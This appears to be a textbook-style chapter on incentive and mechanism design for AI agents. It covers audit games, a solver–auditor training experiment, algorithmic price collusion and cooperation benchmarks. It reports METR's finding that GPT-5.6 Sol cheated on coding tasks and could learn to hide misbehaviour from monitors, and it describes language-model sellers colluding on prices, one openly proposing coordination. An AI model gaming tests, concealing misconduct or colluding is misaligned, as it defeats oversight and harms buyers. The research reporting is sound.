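Most of the schemes described so far depend on the designer seeing what agents do. But a designer often has to pay for that information, by inspecting a factory or testing a model, and cannot afford to check everything. An agent that misbehaves may therefore not be caught.

### When misconduct pays

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968). Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Suppose that misconduct gains an agent g, that the designer detects it with probability p, and that detection costs the agent a penalty f. An agent that cares only about its average payoff misbehaves if

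g > p × f

If the gain is 0.3 and the penalty is 1, the designer has to detect at least 30% of misconduct to deter it. With a penalty of 10, detecting 3% is enough.

Becker finds that when offenders care only about the average penalty they can expect, the cheapest policy is to lower the probability of detection almost to zero and raise the penalty enough to keep that average unchanged. This saves money on catching offenders. But offenders may not care only about the average. Becker cites estimates from US data on seven serious crimes, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the severity of punishment. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe.

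Penalties are also limited because companies cannot pay more than they have. If a developer gains $100 million by skipping a safety test and the regulator detects one in a hundred such omissions, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter it.

### Auditors respond to incentives too

Becker's condition takes the probability of detection as given, but that probability depends on auditors, who have incentives of their own. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which an agent chooses whether to comply and an auditor chooses whether to check. In the intended application to language models, the misconduct might be a persuasive but wrong answer, and the gain might come from earlier training that favoured plausible answers over admissions of uncertainty.

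In the basic version, an audit always reveals whether the agent complied. Misconduct gives the agent an extra gain, but if the auditor checks, the agent loses the penalty gap, the difference between its rewards after a good verdict and a bad one. The auditor incurs a cost for every audit, plus a false-alarm cost if the agent complied, and earns a catch reward if it finds misconduct.

In the only equilibrium, the auditor and the agent both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. For example, if the agent always complied, the auditor would lose by checking and would stop, and the agent would then gain by misbehaving.

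The agent is indifferent when the audit rate times the penalty gap equals the gain from misconduct. The auditor is indifferent when the average reward for catching misconduct equals the average cost of false alarms plus the cost of the audit. Solving these two equations gives

compliance = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

audit rate = gain from misconduct / penalty gap

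The table starts from a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.2, a false-alarm cost of 0.6, a gain from misconduct of 0.3 and a penalty gap of 1, and then changes one value at a time.

| | Compliance | Audit rate | Undetected misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Penalty gap of 2 | 50% | 15% | 42.5% |
| Catch reward of 3 | 78% | 30% | 16% |

Doubling the penalty gap halves the number of audits but doesn't change compliance, so more misconduct goes undetected. At 50% compliance, the auditor gains an average of 0.5 per audit from catches but loses 0.3 to false alarms and 0.2 to the audit itself, for a net payoff of zero. The agent's penalty isn't part of this sum, so changing it cannot change the compliance level at which the auditor is indifferent to auditing. Tripling the catch reward makes audits worthwhile even when misconduct is rarer, so compliance rises.

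Agarwal and colleagues note that political scientists already knew this result as the "paradox of penalties". They also cite laboratory experiments in which higher penalties did reduce inspections, but offenders responded more than the equilibrium predicts. Penalties may therefore deter people more than the formula implies.

The paradox also depends on the auditor being free to stop checking. If the designer could guarantee audits in 31% of cases, the expected penalty for misconduct would be 0.31 and the gain only 0.3, so the agent would always comply, though the designer would still have to pay for audits that never found anything.

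Agarwal and colleagues suggest a cheaper form of guarantee. An auditor flags answers it believes are wrong, and a more expensive judge, such as a human, reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged answers, without telling the agent or the auditor in advance which ones. Both the agent and the auditor can then receive a penalty for an error the auditor missed.

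Suppose the judge reviews every flagged answer and 10% of unflagged ones, and condemns 90% of the wrong answers it reviews and 10% of the correct ones. If the auditor never flags anything, a wrong answer is only 8 percentage points more likely to be penalized than a correct one, so the penalty gap must exceed 3.75 to outweigh a gain of 0.3. If the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, the difference rises to about 56 points, and a penalty gap of 0.54 is enough. Random review can therefore still deter wrong answers when the auditor flags nothing, but only with a much larger penalty gap.

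### Why learners do not settle at the equilibrium

An agent and an auditor that learn gradually can keep circling the equilibrium of 50% compliance and 30% audits, like the two firms choosing technologies in the earlier example. If audits rise above 30%, the agent complies more. Once compliance passes 50%, audits lose money, so the auditor cuts back. When audits fall below 30%, the agent misbehaves more, until auditing becomes worthwhile again.

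The designer would prefer an agent that complies and an auditor that rarely has to check, rather than have the two settle where half of the agent's behaviour is misconduct. Fixed rewards cannot make the preferred outcome an equilibrium as long as misconduct offers any gain. But language models adjust gradually during training, so Agarwal and colleagues argue that a designer could keep them near this outcome by changing the rewards as their behaviour changes. They test this by experiment but do not prove that it works.

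### Training a programmer and an auditor together

The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming. One copy, the solver, either wrote a Python program for a task or declined. The other, the auditor, either wrote a single test meant to expose a fault in the program or declined. The benchmark's own tests then showed whether the program was correct.

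The designer's score for each outcome was separate from the training rewards. An accepted correct program scored 1, a wrong program that the auditor caught scored 0.5, declining scored 0.1, a false alarm scored −0.3 and an undetected wrong program scored −1. A controller chose one of eight sets of training rewards, trained the solver and then the auditor for 75 steps each, and measured the designer's score on other tasks. It repeated this 80 times, favouring sets that had recently scored well but still trying the others.

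Some comparison runs kept the same rewards throughout, and others trained only the solver. The table shows the solver's hallucination rate, the share of all tasks for which it submitted a wrong program.

| Training | Hallucination rate on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards that distinguish many outcomes | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
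| Solver alone | 62.2% |

With changing rewards, the rate was 52% lower than under the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems not used in training, the rate was 56.75% with changing rewards and 84% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, a relative reduction of 32%.

Much of this improvement came from declining more often. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt the tasks it had declined, 86% of its programs failed on the first set of tasks and 99% failed on LiveCodeBench, so it had mostly declined tasks it would have failed. But when forced to attempt every LiveCodeBench task, it failed on 85%, about the same as the original model's hallucination rate. The training seems to have taught it more about when to decline than about how to solve unfamiliar problems. On LiveCodeBench it also solved fewer tasks than the solver trained with fixed rewards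 of 0 or 1, and its designer scored lower than the original model.

Paying a solver to decline does not produce this selectivity on its own. In a separate run without an auditor, the researchers paid the solver 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for declining and nothing for a wrong program. A solver that knew its chances of success would decline only when they were below 10%. This solver declined 97.5% of the held-out tasks and all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks. The main solver-only run in the table, which paid nothing for declining, did not collapse into declining almost every task.

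Under the fixed rewards that distinguish many outcomes, the auditor collapsed into rarely testing, declining 99.7% of the time in one check partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the effect in their theory, in which better behaviour by the solver removes the auditor's reason to check. That explanation is only partly convincing, because about 60% of the solver's held-out answers were still wrong. These rewards also deducted 2 points for an invalid test, twice what the auditor earned for catching an error, which may have been enough to deter a weak auditor from testing.

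It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. The controller used each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their value were almost equal. Changing the rewards at random might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test this. Longer periods between changes did help. With the same total amount of training, results were better with 40 rounds than with 80, and worse with 160.

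Each result comes from a single training run, so another run could turn out differently. Programming is also unusually well suited to this method, because running a program against tests gives a clear pass or fail.

### When the measure misses part of the job

Even an honest auditor can check only what the designer knows how to measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent whose work has several parts, some easier to measure than others. Rewarding one part then affects how the agent divides its effort as well as how hard it works.

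Suppose a programmer will work 10 hours for a fixed wage and doesn't care how the hours are split between adding features, which the employer can count, and improving reliability, which the employer cannot observe. If the product's value is the hours spent on features multiplied by the hours spent on reliability, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. A small bonus per feature leads the programmer to spend all 10 hours on features, which reduces the value to zero. A larger bonus might persuade the programmer to work 12 hours, but all 12 would go into features and the value would still be zero.

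The model can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good objective measures of output and employees respond strongly to incentives. An accurate measure does not solve the problem, because the employer in this example already counts the features correctly. The employer would also need to reward reliability, or keep the reward for features low enough not to draw effort away from reliability.

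Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving the designer's goal. Thoma and colleagues suspected a form of it when their generator's contracts did much better on predicted equilibria than on exact ones. Making the reward larger in response only strengthens the incentive to score well on the measure without achieving the goal.

A June 2026 evaluation shows how far gaming can distort a measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

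METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
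|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

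The way a tester scores cheating can greatly change a model's result. Suppose a model honestly completes 30 tasks out of 100, cheats on 40 and fails the other 30. Its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the 40 tasks it cheated on and scores it on the remaining 60.

If a developer used such a score as a training reward, counting detected cheating as failure would only weakly deter it. On a task that the model would have failed anyway, being caught doesn't lower its score, so by Becker's condition any chance of escaping detection makes cheating worthwhile. Scoring detected cheating below honest failure would change that. But penalties apply only to cheating that the monitor detects, so training can favour concealment as well as honesty.

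For this reason, METR found it reassuring that much of the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR could become more concerned if future models show far less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

METR also says its independence was limited because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

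### Rules that lead non-compliant providers to stay out

AI providers usually know more about their models than a regulator who sees only how the models behave on a sample of tests. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) design rules that use this difference, aiming for every compliant provider to enter the market and every non-compliant one to choose to stay out.

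A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the provider can earn for each test result, up to a cap. The menu works if non-compliant providers expect to earn no more than the fee from any licence, and each compliant provider expects to earn more than the fee from at least one.

Suppose the fee is 15 and the cap is 250, as in one of the paper's experiments. Under a simple licence, the provider can earn 250 if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A provider gains from entering only if its chance of passing is above 6%, since 6% of 250 is 15. A provider whose compliant model passes 60% of the time expects to earn 150, so it enters. If non-compliant models pass at most 6% of the time, their providers have no reason to pay the fee and stay out, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that any particular provider broke the rules.

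The regulator can also accumulate evidence over many questions. Suppose a model must answer more than 80% of questions correctly. The licence starts with a value of 15, and the provider chooses a stake that multiplies the licence's value by 1.1 for each correct answer and by 0.6 for each wrong one. At exactly 80% accuracy, the expected multiplier is 1, so the provider cannot expect to earn more than the fee. At 70%, it is 0.95, and the licence tends to lose value. At 90%, it is 1.05, and the licence typically reaches its cap of 250 after about 80 questions.

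Singh and colleagues prove that a menu of this kind exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions of test results is convex and closed. This means that borderline cases and all random mixtures of non-compliant behaviour must count as non-compliant.

Suppose a rule requires a service to be more than 75% accurate for each of two groups of users. One service is 100% accurate for the first group and 60% for the second, and another has the reverse results, so neither complies. A mixture that gives each service's answers half the time is 80% accurate for both groups, so it complies. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of theirs, so if neither of them can expect to recover the fee, the mixture cannot either. The regulator therefore has to exclude a compliant service or admit a non-compliant one.

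The same problem affects most checklists that require a provider to pass every item, even if each item would work as a rule on its own. A regulator can treat all mixtures of non-compliant behaviour as non-compliant, which excludes every violator but also some providers that meet the original rule. It can instead use a different measure, such as a weighted average of accuracy across groups, but then good results for one group can offset poor results for another.

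Singh and colleagues tested a licence on image classifiers that told land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared in front of water. A model trained in the ordinary way often relied on the background, and its licence never earned back the fee of 15. The licence of a model trained to do well on every combination of bird and background rose in value to the cap of 250. Another simulation tested a fairness rule that allowed a difference of up to 0.6 between two groups, using an imperfect estimate of that difference. Providers entered only when their difference was about 0.45 or less, so some that complied with the rule stayed out.

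These guarantees assume that providers are rational and know how their own models will perform. A provider that mistakenly expects its non-compliant model to pass 60% of the time would pay the fee, and up to 6% of such providers would get a valuable licence by luck. The cap must also cover everything a provider can gain from being in the market. A provider that expects further profits from getting ahead of its rivals might enter with a non-compliant model even if it expects to lose money on the licence.

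## Markets where learning algorithms already set prices and bids

Many companies already let software set their prices. In 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing (study cited in Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Delta, Virgin Atlantic and other airlines have since adopted pricing tools based on generative AI (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024, revised 2026). In online advertising auctions, automated bidding is now the dominant approach (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, *Paying to Do Better*, 2024).

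In these markets the designer is the platform or auctioneer, whose rules determine what a price or a bid earns. It usually wants the agents to compete, but they would all earn more if they didn't. Calvano and colleagues simulate two sellers with similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If each seller considers only the current period, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34 from each. At those prices, a seller could earn 0.41 by cutting its price to 1.66, if the other didn't change its price. The sellers therefore face something like a prisoner's dilemma, except that buyers benefit when the sellers defect.

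### How sellers learn to punish price cuts

The simulated sellers use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future profit from charging price a when the prices in the last period were s. After every period, the seller updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the seller has just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is the highest entry for that pair. The learning rate α sets the weight of new experience, and δ sets how much future profits count. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 pairs of past prices and 3,375 entries in each seller's table. A seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and does so less often over time.

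Because the table has separate entries for different past prices, a seller can learn what happens after a price cut. Suppose δ is 0.95 and both sellers charge the monopoly price. Keeping that price forever is worth 0.337/0.05, or about 6.75. Cutting the price to 1.66 brings in an extra 0.07 at once, so it pays only if the profits that follow are still worth more than 6.67, about 1% less than before. Even a short spell of low prices afterwards makes the cut unprofitable. A no-regret learner ignores the rival's response, so it would count not cutting the price as a missed gain.

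Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with one representative choice of settings. On average, the sellers earned 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made over competitive pricing. To see what was keeping prices high, the researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for one period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. The first seller also kept its price low in the next period, so it seems to have learned to expect the response. In most cases, both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the seller that made it.

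High prices alone would not prove collusion, since software that learns badly might also charge too much. But prices were close to competitive when the sellers could not remember past prices and so could not punish a price cut. When δ was only 0.35, the sellers earned 16% of the extra profit. Adding sellers weakened collusion without ending it, as three sellers still earned 64% of the extra profit and four earned 56%.

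The main doubt is whether any company would wait for its software to learn this. With settings in the middle of the range, the sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 19 months if they change prices every minute. Prices start to rise much earlier, but a competitor might exploit the software while it is still experimenting.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training period. Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each copy received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. The prompt made long-run profit the top priority and didn't suggest colluding or mention that the competitor was also a language model.

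The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt contained repeated reminders that profit was important, and the other included a note that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. The first led to much higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level. A company could therefore raise its prices by using wording that looks harmless to a regulator.

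Fish and colleagues also tested whether concerns about price wars in the models' notes and plans kept prices up. They reset the runs to an early period and replaced one model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, after which it set substantially higher prices. In the original runs, however, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans contained "price war" or "pricing war". The researchers describe these concerns as a contributing factor, and other factors may matter more.

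GPT-4 is now an old model, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold for GPT-5.2 too. The paper also reports similar behaviour among buyers in first-price auctions.

Sellers in real markets differ from each other more than two copies of one model do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights, and changed one feature of the sellers at a time.

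| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning seller that still learns | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
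| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

A short-sighted seller gives less weight to future punishment, and a seller with little data cannot detect whether its rival has cut prices. Differences in model size had almost no effect on prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Buyers still paid 8% more than the competitive price when a language model competed with a Q-learning seller that continued to learn. Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with Q-learning disrupts collusion entirely, because the two never settled on stable high prices. For buyers, that conclusion is too strong, since the markup was slightly larger than in the test with unequal data, where the paper rates collusion as medium. Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when sellers used different pricing agents, so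 a mixture of algorithms is not a reliable safeguard. Adding competitors helped buyers only once there were at least four sellers, since prices were higher with three than with two.

Keppo and colleagues also report that GPT-5-mini was sensitive to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Such an instruction is easy to add, but a seller has little reason to include it unless someone checks the prompt or penalises high prices.

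The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through their prices, but agents that can send messages may collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by the testing company Andon Labs on Claude Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. The model proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". Sellers can also collude by dividing up products, as language models did in simulations described in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several goods to supply.

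### Evidence from real markets

All of these results come from simulations. In real markets, researchers can observe prices but rarely the software that sets them. The best-known field study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), covers petrol stations in Germany. The stations did not disclose whether they used pricing algorithms, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in measures such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. According to a summary by Keppo and colleagues, the researchers found that algorithmic pricing increased margins only when all local competitors adopted it.

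This pattern suggests weaker competition. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained. But the method may misclassify some stations, and it doesn't show whether the software learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano's sellers did, or followed fixed rules that its programmers wrote.

Evidence from other industries is less specific. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, in which companies that adopted AI pricing later increased their markups faster. Collusion could explain this result, but so could better predictions of what customers will pay. It could also be that companies with growing markups tend to invest in AI.

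### Sending buyers to cheaper sellers

An online marketplace can reward sellers for low prices without paying them, because it decides which products buyers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) compare two rules for doing this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*.

Under the simpler rule, the platform shows buyers only the products with the lowest prices in that period. If sellers compete normally, this pushes prices down to cost, because a seller that charges more than the others gets no customers.

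The rule often fails when sellers collude and are patient. In the earlier two-seller example, suppose the platform shows only the cheaper product and picks one at random if the prices are equal. Colluding sellers would both charge about 1.80. The seller on display earns 0.55, so each averages 0.276 per period. A seller that charges slightly less gets the full 0.55 once, but the other can respond by cutting its price to cost, after which neither earns anything. If δ is 0.5 or more, collusion is worth at least as much as that one-time gain. Software that changes prices many times a day easily meets this condition, because profits a few minutes away are worth almost as much as profits now.

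Johnson and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of Q-learning sellers with δ at 0.95. They measured its effect on buyers by consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

| | More distinct products | Close substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Price the sellers learned without the rule | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Change in price when buyers see one product | −7% | −8% |
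| Change in consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |

When the products were more distinct, the price cut was too small to make up for the loss of choice. The researchers also tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with the platform restricting what 70% of buyers saw. The rule helped buyers in 13% of the combinations when the products were more distinct, and in 83% when they were close substitutes.

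The second rule also depends on past prices. The seller on display keeps its position in the next period if it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed cushion. Collusion depends on the threat of punishment after a price cut, and the cushion protects the seller that makes the cut.

Suppose the cushion is 1.30. A seller can break the agreement by charging just under 1.80, earn 0.55 and win the protected position. It then charges 1.30, and no rival can take its place, because a rival would have to undercut it by more than 1.30, which would require a negative price. The seller earns 0.28 in every later period, slightly more than its 0.276 share of the collusive profits. Breaking the agreement is therefore more profitable than keeping it, no matter how patient the seller is. Either seller could do this, and the collusive profits are too small to give both sellers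 more than they would gain by breaking the agreement. Johnson and colleagues prove that the only stable outcome in this case is a price equal to cost.

Q-learning sellers responded strongly to this rule even when they valued the future highly. Prices were much lower than under the simple rule, and consumer surplus rose by more than 75% in some cases. Johnson and colleagues again conclude in the 2023 *Econometrica* version that a platform may need rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally.

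The unequal treatment can keep out new sellers. In the example, a new seller that could make the product for 0.50 could not displace the protected seller, even by giving its product away. A smaller cushion would let the new seller in, but might not stop very patient sellers from colluding. The platform also has to want lower prices. Johnson and colleagues find that helping buyers can raise the platform's profit, but this depends on how it charges sellers. A platform that takes a percentage of sales revenue may lose money if prices fall by a larger percentage than the number of units sold rises.

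All the sellers in these simulations used Q-learning, so it is unclear whether language models would respond the same way. The rule would also do little against sellers who divide up the products, because a buyer looking for a particular product would find only one seller. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes more broadly how measures against human cartels could apply to AI agents.

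### The same traders under different rules

A designer can also change how buyers and sellers meet. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the traders and their payoffs the same and varied only the rules of exchange. Four language models acted as buyers who valued a product at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four as sellers with costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome is a total gain of 120 from three trades. A fourth trade would reduce the total because the last buyer values the product at less than the last seller's cost.

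| Rule | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: sealed offers, matched centrally | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction: traders arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices, buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices, sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Random pairs bargain | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The call market did best because traders only had to state acceptable prices, and the rule then matched buyers with sellers. When the platform paired traders at random, a trade could fail simply because the buyer got an expensive seller.

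The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but only 14% when buyers posted them. The side that set prices evidently made more generous offers than it needed to. This is the reverse of what happened in the pricing experiments, but the markets here had four sellers and lasted only five periods, so the sellers had little chance to learn to cooperate.

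No rule was best for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gains in the call market and 35% in the continuous double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 64% and 81%. A platform that chose its rules by testing one model could therefore end up with rules that work badly for another. Each combination of model and rule was tested in only ten markets, and the models received no training in trading, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

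### Bidders that pay each other

So far, the designer has offered the rewards. Kolumbus and colleagues examine what happens when learning agents can also pay each other. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, one player could pay the other 1.01 for cooperating. Cooperation then becomes the second player's dominant strategy. The first player defects and earns 3 − 1.01 = 1.99, while the second earns 1.01. Both earn more than the 1 they would each get if both defected.

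In an auction, the agents can make such gains at the auctioneer's expense. Suppose two bidders compete in every round for an identical item, worth 1 to the first bidder and 0.5 to the second. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both bid their true values, the first bidder wins and the auctioneer receives 0.5.

The first bidder can instead have its agent pay the other agent 0.01 whenever the other agent bids zero. It also commits its own agent to pay the other agent 10 if its own agent bids anything except 1. Bidding 1 is then dominant for the first agent. The second agent cannot win without paying more than the item is worth to it, so it bids zero and collects 0.01. The first bidder wins the item at a price of zero and keeps 0.99 after paying the second agent.

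The commitment matters because an agent that faces only bids of zero could win just as cheaply with a low bid. If its bids drifted down, the second agent would start to compete again. The promise to bid 10 costs nothing as long as the second agent keeps bidding zero, much like the free offers in k-implementation.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Without payments, agents that favour the bids with the best record can settle only where the first bidder wins at a price of about 0.5. The first bidder's most profitable one-sided payment is half of the second bidder's value, here 0.25, whenever the second agent bids zero. The second agent then bids zero 75% of the time. The first agent cannot bid zero every time, because the second would outbid it by a tiny amount. Both agents therefore vary their bids between 0 and 0.25. The formulas that Kolumbus and colleagues derive give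 the following averages per round:

| | Auctioneer's revenue | First bidder's payoff | Second bidder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, true values | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second-price, with payments | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| First-price, without payments | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| First-price, with payments | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The first-price auction protects some of the auctioneer's revenue, but it reduces the total value created by 9%, because the second bidder now wins about 18% of the time and the item is worth only half as much to that bidder.

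Kolumbus and colleagues simulated 100,000 first-price auctions between agents that learned by a version of multiplicative weights. The distribution of bids and the share of auctions each agent won closely matched the theory. Their proof for second-price auctions covers any number of bidders and any no-regret algorithm, as long as the two highest values differ. For first-price auctions with more than two bidders, they prove that someone has a reason to start paying, but they don't prove how far revenue would fall.

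Kolumbus and colleagues cite studies of large auction datasets in which real bidders behaved broadly like no-regret learners, but the payments remain theoretical. They would have to be made outside the auction, and the researchers suggest using blockchain platforms. An auctioneer who detected the payments could exclude the bidders involved.

An auctioneer who cannot detect collusion could set a minimum price. In the second-price example, a minimum of 0.40 would still leave the first bidder with a reason to buy, and would raise revenue from zero to 0.40 per round. But to set the minimum, the auctioneer needs to know roughly what the item is worth to the bidders, and collusion hides this. Past bids would include a bid of zero from a bidder who would have paid up to 0.50.

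## How language-model agents respond to contracts, reputation and punishment

In the pricing markets, the designer wanted agents to compete. In most social dilemmas it wants them to cooperate, and instead of paying them itself, it can change how they deal with each other. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such changes in their CoopEval benchmark, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as "A0". The models played four games:

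- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the first section.
- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps or contributes one unit. Contributions grow by half and the players share the result equally, so a contributed unit returns only 0.5 to its contributor. Each player ends up with 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each seller therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both name 2.
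- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the investor trusts and the partner shares. A partner who keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing. An investor who expects this holds the money back, and both get 4.

### Changing how agents deal with each other

Under repetition, the same players stayed together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under the two reputation designs, agents met new partners every round. In the simpler design, an agent saw what its partner had done in the last three rounds. The richer design also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others.

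A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 instead of the 1 from defecting if the other player also delegates, and the same as defecting if the other player doesn't.

Under a contract, the agents pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose each player must pay 1.5 to a partner who cooperates. Cooperating then earns 2 against a cooperator, compared with 1.5 for defecting, and 1.5 against a defector, compared with 1 for defecting, so cooperation is dominant. The payments cancel out when both cooperate, so the scheme costs nothing beyond enforcement. An outside designer who can only make payments must spend 2 each time the pair plays.

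The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all players voted for the proposals they approved of, and the group played under the winning one. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts and the richer reputation design can support cooperation in equilibrium, as repetition can. The proofs rely on the same threat of a return to defection, and the reputation result also requires a high enough probability of another round.

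Universal defection also remains an equilibrium in every case. In a repeated game, cooperating with a partner who will always defect only loses points. If everyone defects regardless of reputation, a good record brings no benefit. Delegating gains nothing when the other players don't delegate, and accepting a contract has no effect when another player rejects it.

### What the six models did

The researchers matched the models in every possible combination. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The figures for single games are the paper's average payoffs, converted to the same scale.

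| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simpler | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, richer | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

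In the unmodified games, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

Contracts did best on average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. A mediator works best there when all three players delegate to it, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't. Contracts were easier for the weaker models to use. In the same game, 94% of proposed contracts gave players at least as high a payoff for contributing as for keeping their unit, whatever the others did, and one good proposal was usually enough for the whole group.

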